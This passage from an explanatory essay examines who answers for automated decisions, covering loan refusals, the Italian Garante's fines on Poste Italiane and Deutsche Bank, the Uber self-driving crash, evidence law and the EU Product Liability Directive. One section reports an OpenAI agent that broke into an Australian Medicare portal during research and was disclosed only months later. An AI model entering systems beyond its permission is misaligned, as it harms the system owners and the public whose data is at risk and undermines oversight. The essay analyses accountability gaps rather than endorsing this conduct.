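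Even on Rudl's reading, the change would weaken consent records. If a company could train a model on recordings of customers' calls without asking them, it would have no consent to document. A customer could object, but only if she knew that the company was using her call.

The European Parliament is due to agree its position on the Digital Omnibus in February 2027 and cannot start negotiating the final text with the Council until it does. Its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft in June. The draft largely preserves safeguards for people's data rights and for automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break* notes that it leaves out some issues on which the political groups disagree. Members have since proposed more than 1,000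 amendments on the GDPR and the related privacy rules for electronic communications, by the count in noyb's *Ranking* (2026).

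## Who answers for what the records show

Suppose the refused loan applicant gets every record she asks for and finds the car loan she had already paid off. She still needs someone at the lender to explain the mistake, and someone with power over the lender in case it does nothing.

In a widely used 2007 definition, the political scientist Mark Bovens describes accountability as a relationship between an actor, here the lender, and a forum, such as a court, regulator or ombudsman. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

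Records are only the first step in holding someone responsible. Kroll (2020), in *Accountability in Computer Systems*, describes them as the "accounts" a forum needs before it can decide who was responsible. The lender's log might show that its software counted debt payments of 1,800 a month. Somebody at the lender has to explain why it relied on an old credit file, and a forum has to decide whether the explanation is good enough. Even a forum with all the facts may have too little power, as the tribunals did under Robodebt.

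People also disagree about what the lender should answer for. Kroll points out that a complaint about a credit score may concern whether the score predicts repayment, how the lender used it, or whether lending as a whole is unfair to disadvantaged groups. One applicant's log can help only with how the lender used her score.

### When one organisation must answer and another has the evidence

The lender may have a legal duty to explain its refusal without having all the records it needs to do so. If it rents its model and buys its credit files, the evidence might be spread out like this:

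| What the applicant wants to know | Who probably has the record |
|---|---|
| Where the 1,800 came from | The credit bureau |
| Which version of the model scored her | The provider |
| What the model received and returned | The lender, or the company that hosts the model |
| Why the cut-off was 0.80 | The lender |

According to Piernot's *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, businesses that connect their software to an outside AI service often log the inputs and outputs, but not the model version, the instructions the model received or the thresholds that shaped the result. A lender with only these logs may be unable to say which version of the model scored an applicant.

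Spreading the work also makes it easier for everyone to blame someone else, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. Kroll gives the example of the European rocket Ariane 5, which destroyed itself on its first flight in 1996 because of a software fault, at a direct cost of about US$370 million. Programmers, designers, test engineers and project managers could all have caught the fault. The inquiry spread responsibility among them, and no individual had to answer for it. But the European Space Agency was responsible for the whole programme, and engineering practices changed significantly. The companies behind a loan decision have no common management that could take responsibility in this way.

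*Digital Decisions, Tangible Consequences* (Rana, 2026) proposes that a company should bear more responsibility if it controls the system's design, its data or the dealings with other businesses, if it could have predicted or reduced the harm, and if nobody else has the evidence that affected people need. A provider with the only copy of the logs could not then avoid responsibility by calling itself a mere supplier. This seems a fair way to divide responsibility, but it could leave the applicant arguing with four companies about who controlled what.

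It would be simpler for an applicant if the operator had to answer for the whole decision and then recover its losses from its suppliers. The operator chose the system, and the applicant usually knows the operator's name. A small lender may be unable to force a large AI company to hand over logs, but unlike the applicant, it can ask for access to them before it signs the contract.

### The Italian loan decisions

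Sometimes the affected person does not know which organisation made the decision. In Italy, the postal company Poste Italiane takes applications for BancoPosta loans and suggests a suitable product, while Deutsche Bank assesses the applicants and decides who gets a loan. Help Consumatori's *Prestiti BancoPosta, il Garante Privacy sanziona Poste Italiane* quotes a note describing this division from the Garante, the country's data protection authority.

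The bank refused a Poste employee's loan application. She then discovered that the bank had entered her net income and existing financial commitments in a platform it shared with Poste. Rijo (2026), in *Italy fines Poste Italiane €48,000 over BancoPosta loan privacy notice*, quotes her complaint that all Poste staff who handled loan applications could read the entry, as could anyone using the director's workstation at one post office. The privacy notice had said the bank would tell Poste only the outcome of the credit check.

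She complained to the Garante about the bank in January 2024. The Garante's staff asked whether she wanted to include Poste, her employer, and she said yes.

The companies' contracts described each of them as a processor, an organisation that handles data on another's behalf, but on 7 October 2026 the Garante decided that both were independent controllers because each used the data for its own purposes. Each company should therefore have told applicants in its notice that the other would receive their data. The Garante fined Poste €48,000 and Deutsche Bank €33,000, and gave the bank six months to correct its notice. Poste had defended its short notice by citing "privacy fatigue", but the Garante held that a company cannot leave out essential facts to keep a notice brief.

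Kerry Thornhill discusses the consequences for a refused borrower in Contestability's *Before a refused applicant can contest the grounds*. The bank says applicants receive only the final result, through Poste. Someone who had seen a notice naming only Poste would probably ask Poste for her file, although the bank had assessed her. If the two companies had been joint controllers, the GDPR would have let her send her request to either one. As independent controllers, each answers for its own use of the data, so she has to ask the right one.

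The decisions concern privacy notices. As Contestability makes clear, the Garante did not find that software had made the refusal, or consider whether the bank had given good enough reasons. Both companies erased the employee's data during the investigation, as she had asked. That dealt with her complaint, but it would have left her with less evidence if she had later contested the refusal.

### What a reviewer's signature proves

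An operator may also answer a complaint by saying that an employee made the decision. Suppose the lender's record reads "reviewed and approved, 3.15", with the loan officer's digital signature. This is good evidence that someone used her key to approve the refusal, but not that she thought about it. Uber's claim that its employees had made the decisions failed on appeal in Amsterdam for much the same reason.

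A more useful record of the loan officer's review would include:

- what she saw, and whether she read the application before or after she saw the score;
- when she opened the file and when she decided;
- what she checked for herself, such as whether the car loan was still open;
- her reasons, including her answer to anything the applicant had said;
- what she had the power to do, such as approve the loan, ask for documents or only refer the case to a manager.

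Her workload matters too. If she reviews 200 files in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, she has two minutes and 15 seconds for each, which is hardly enough time to phone a car dealer.

How often reviewers overrule the software is an ambiguous measure of how well they check it. A loan officer who agrees with 99% of the scores may be accepting them without checking, or the software may be very good. A better test is to slip files with known mistakes into her work. If she catches only three of 20, her signature on the other files is weak evidence that she checked them properly. Airports test the staff who watch X-ray screens in a similar way, by adding fake images of weapons to the scans of real bags.

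A signature can also put the blame on the wrong person. Kroll notes that accidents involving autonomous systems are often attributed to "human error" even when the human had little real control. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever the company's software was driving, and relied on the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, to step in. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber but charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

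Vasquez was partly at fault. A camera inside the car had filmed her looking away from the road, and US crash investigators blamed her inattention while also criticising Uber's safety management. The video recorded only what she did that night, so investigators needed Uber's design records and safety procedures to judge the company's part.

Vasquez could at least have braked, but a loan officer may have less power if she needs a manager's permission to depart from a score and each request counts against her in her appraisal. The lender should record those conditions, and the manager who set them should sign the record. Once its main rules for high-risk systems apply, the AI Act will require operators to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The applicant rarely needs the officer's name, because her claim is normally against the lender, but she does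 need to know that somebody with the power to change the decision considered her case. An appeal body can get the name if it needs to question the officer.

### Harm from a stranger's AI agent

The refused applicant chose to deal with the lender, but AI agents can also affect people who have no relationship with the organisation running them. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the following weeks from almost 100 pages of messages that the government gave parliament in November.

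| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent entered the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff began dealing with the email | 84 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learned of the breach | 92 |

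OpenAI was both the provider and the operator, so it was in the best position to know about the incident, but it recorded it only after a review of billions of past agent runs. Services Australia might have noticed unusual activity on its portal, but the published timeline does not show that anyone did. The millions of people who use Medicare had no way to find out.

It is less clear who had to tell whom. Australian privacy law generally requires an organisation that holds personal information to notify people of a breach likely to cause them serious harm. Services Australia ran the portal, but OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records or other personal information. If the agent accessed none, the law probably required neither organisation to notify patients. A law about personal information therefore leaves a gap when an agent breaks into a government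 system without reaching any.

Prime Minister Albanese said that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that he told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed, and that the breach may have affected three other government systems. Such a complaint can embarrass a company but does not oblige it to hand over its logs.

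The law could require an agent's operator to notify the owner of any system the agent enters without permission, whether or not it reaches personal data. The GDPR gives organisations 72 hours after becoming aware of a personal data breach to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Under the same time limit, OpenAI would have had to tell Services Australia by about 15 August, 26 days before it did. The limit would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the incident, so operators would also need a duty to check their agents' activity promptly. Notices should go to someone who will read them. OpenAI emailed an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where the message waited for almost 36 hours.

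The statement that the agent reached no personal information comes from OpenAI's own review. Services Australia could check it against the portal's records, if those are complete. Figuera similarly wants the service that receives an agent's action to write the receipt. The AI safety legislation that the Australian government plans for 2027 could settle who must give notice and who may inspect the agent's logs.

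### When the records are missing

In an English case from 1722, *Armory v Delamirie*, a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones. The goldsmith did not produce them in court, so the judge told the jury to assume they were of the finest quality. This is an adverse inference, in which a court assumes that missing evidence would have hurt the party that should have produced it.

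Courts are often more cautious about penalising the loss of electronic records, since companies have good reasons to delete data. Under US federal rules, a party has to preserve relevant records once it should expect a lawsuit. If it loses them through carelessness and nothing can replace them, the judge can order measures to repair the harm to the other side. But the party must have meant to deprive the other side of the records before the judge can tell a jury to presume they were unfavourable. A lender that routinely deletes its logs before anyone complains is therefore fairly safe from either consequence.

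EU discrimination law can help people who have no records of their own. In the *Danfoss* case of 1989, a union showed that a Danish company paid men about 7% more than women on average, under a pay system that employees could not understand. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that in such a case the employer must prove that its pay is not discriminatory. In 2012 the Court held that a rejected job applicant, Galina Meister, had no right to learn whom the employer had hired, but that a refusal to disclose any information could count towards a presumption of discrimination. An applicant rejected by an opaque screening tool could rely on the same reasoning, though she would also need some other sign of discrimination.

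People can occasionally make their own evidence. Rana describes a US case against iTutorGroup, whose hiring software, according to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The company settled for US$365,000 in 2023. The commission said an applicant who reapplied with a later date of birth and otherwise identical details got an interview. She did not need the company's logs, but only because the rule was so crude.

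The EU's revised Product Liability Directive also sets rules for people harmed by defective products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, but normally has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it.

If she presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose its relevant evidence. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. If it is still excessively difficult for her to prove that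 the product was defective or that the defect caused the damage, especially because the technology is complex, she may have to show only that this is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of personal files. It does not cover purely financial loss, breach of privacy or discrimination on its own, so the refused borrower and the rejected job applicant cannot use it.

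In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that might have helped people bring claims that someone had been at fault. It would have let courts order the provider or operator of a high-risk system to disclose evidence about it, and presume a breach of duty if the company refused. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally did so that October. Such claims now depend mostly on each country's own rules about fault and evidence.

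### A claim in the ninth month

Suppose the tenant with the leaking ceiling lives in an EU country and calls her landlord on 3 May 2027. As before, the landlord's AI agent misreads the plumber's reply, cancels the visit and closes the job. Two days later part of the ceiling falls and breaks the tenant's wrist.

The management company that runs the agent automatically deletes its logs after six months, so the log of the cancellation is deleted on 3 November. The AI Act's minimum period for keeping logs does not apply, because a repairs agent is not a high-risk system. The wrist heals badly, and the tenant makes a claim on 20 January 2028, in the ninth month.

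| Record | Who had it | Does it still exist? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's steps | The management company | No |
| The model's reading of the reply | The AI developer, if it kept a copy | Perhaps |
| The plumber's reply and the cancellation | The plumber's booking system | Probably |
| The tenant's call, photographs and hospital notes | The tenant | Yes |

Her claim against the landlord hardly needs the log. A landlord usually must repair a serious leak once it has been reported, and remains responsible even if an agent handles repairs. She can prove that she called and that nobody came. The landlord may then have to pay her and try to recover the money from the management company, and the missing log matters mainly for that second claim.

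If she sues the management company for carelessness, the court will ask what the company expected in November. If the landlord had told the company in May that the tenant was in hospital, it should probably have saved the log, and the court may assume the log would have hurt the company's case. If nobody had told the company about the injury, the deletion was routine and proves little.

She could also sue the AI developer under the Product Liability Directive, if the agent's software reached the market after 9 December 2026. The plumber's reply and the cancellation a minute later make a defect plausible, so the court could order the developer to disclose the evidence it has. If the developer kept the model's output but refuses to produce it, the court presumes a defect. The duty covers only evidence at the developer's disposal, so a developer that never had the log would not lose the case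 just because the management company deleted it.

The tenant would then have to argue that the cancellation was an obvious malfunction, or that a defect is likely but excessively difficult for her to prove. The developer might answer that it had instructed operators to have a person confirm every closed job. If true, this weakens her claim against the developer and strengthens the one against the management company.

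All of this would have been easier if the tenant had written to the management company in May and asked it to keep the log. Under the GDPR, people who need their personal data for a legal claim can require an organisation to keep it when it would otherwise be deleted, and this right would have covered the entries about her. But to use it before November, she would have had to know that the company existed and that its agent had cancelled the plumber.
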